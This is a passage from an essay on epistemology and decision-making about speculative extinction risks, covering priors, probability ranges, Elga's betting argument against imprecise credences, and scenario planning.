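- The company can recall a bad batch. The laboratory may be unable to recall the organism.
- Food scientists would probably recognise a dangerous ingredient, while biologists may not know what to look for in the organism.

Each of these affects whether an unknown mechanism could do enough damage, though none is itself a mechanism. A pathway to extinction has to reach nearly everyone and continue despite attempts to stop it. The cereal almost certainly meets neither condition, but we can't yet say that about the organism.

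This reasoning justifies a higher credence for the organism but doesn't determine how high. People have carried thousands of species to new continents, and some have wiped out native species, but none has come close to wiping out humanity. Extinction looks very unlikely if we class the organism with these introductions, but the record is less relevant if we emphasise its unfamiliar chemistry. A sensible person might therefore put the probability at 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, and should assign the cereal a much lower probability than either.

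One commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* similarly bases a prior on a technology's power. He thinks people will plausibly build AI systems more powerful than humans within a century, and that a 50 per cent prior for existential risk might not be unreasonable for a technology that powerful. Power is relevant because a weak technology can't overcome human resistance. But power alone doesn't justify a prior of 50 per cent, since a powerful system might remain under control or have no reason to harm anyone.

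The burden of proof is more useful for deciding what to allow than for deciding what to believe. Regulators make a drug company show that its product is safe before selling it, even if they expect most new drugs to be fairly safe, because approving a dangerous drug can be worse than delaying a good one. For the same reason, a government could require a safety case for the organism but not for the cereal. How much evidence it should demand depends on how much risk it will accept. With a limit as strict as Kent's, even a credence of one in a billion would be too high.

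### Giving a range

Someone who can't choose between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion might report the whole range. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger pulling objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No exact number seems clearly right as your credence that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers would therefore allow a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

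A range of estimates for the risk can be enough for a decision. Suppose a precaution would remove a hazard's extinction risk but cause harm we consider as bad as 1,000 deaths. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1 in 8 million.

| Range for the risk of human extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million | 8 to 800 | Don't take the precaution |
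| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 to 800,000 | Take it |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 | 8 to 800,000 | The range doesn't settle it |

In the first two rows, people can stop arguing about the exact probability. In the third, research is worthwhile if it could show whether the risk is above or below 1 in 8 million. If people have to decide before that research is done, they need another rule, such as preparing for the highest probability in the range. That rule gives great influence to whoever sets that upper limit.

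Elga himself rejects using ranges for credences. Suppose your credence in a claim ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. One bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second loses $10 if the claim is false and wins $15 if it is true. Each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in your range, so you may decline both, even though taking both would guarantee you $5. You could avoid this by considering the bets together, but a government that makes its safety decisions one at a time, in different departments, may not be able to do so.

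For an unlisted mechanism, a probability range from 0 to 1 would be accurate but useless, and narrowing it takes the same judgements as choosing a single number. Still, unlike a single figure of 1 in 100,000, a range shows readers how uncertain those judgements are.

### Possibilities without numbers

Curry takes from Gregor Betz an approach that doesn't use probabilities. A scenario stays under consideration until someone refutes it, even if nobody knows whether its probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

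A decision-maker can use a list of such scenarios to test plans. If stored food would help after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease, it may be worth buying no matter which is most likely. Thorstad thinks such methods often work better than probabilities for forecasts fifty or a hundred years ahead, and says governments and oil companies already use scenario planning for this purpose.

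The method is much less helpful when precautions compete for money. Every option, including doing nothing, could lead to some disaster that hasn't been ruled out, so a rule of avoiding every possible catastrophe would forbid everything. Chappell objects, in the comments on Thorstad's post, that people who refuse to assign a probability effectively give the danger no weight. This is often true of budgets, but officials could set aside money for unrefuted scenarios. They would need at least a rough idea of the probabilities to decide how much.
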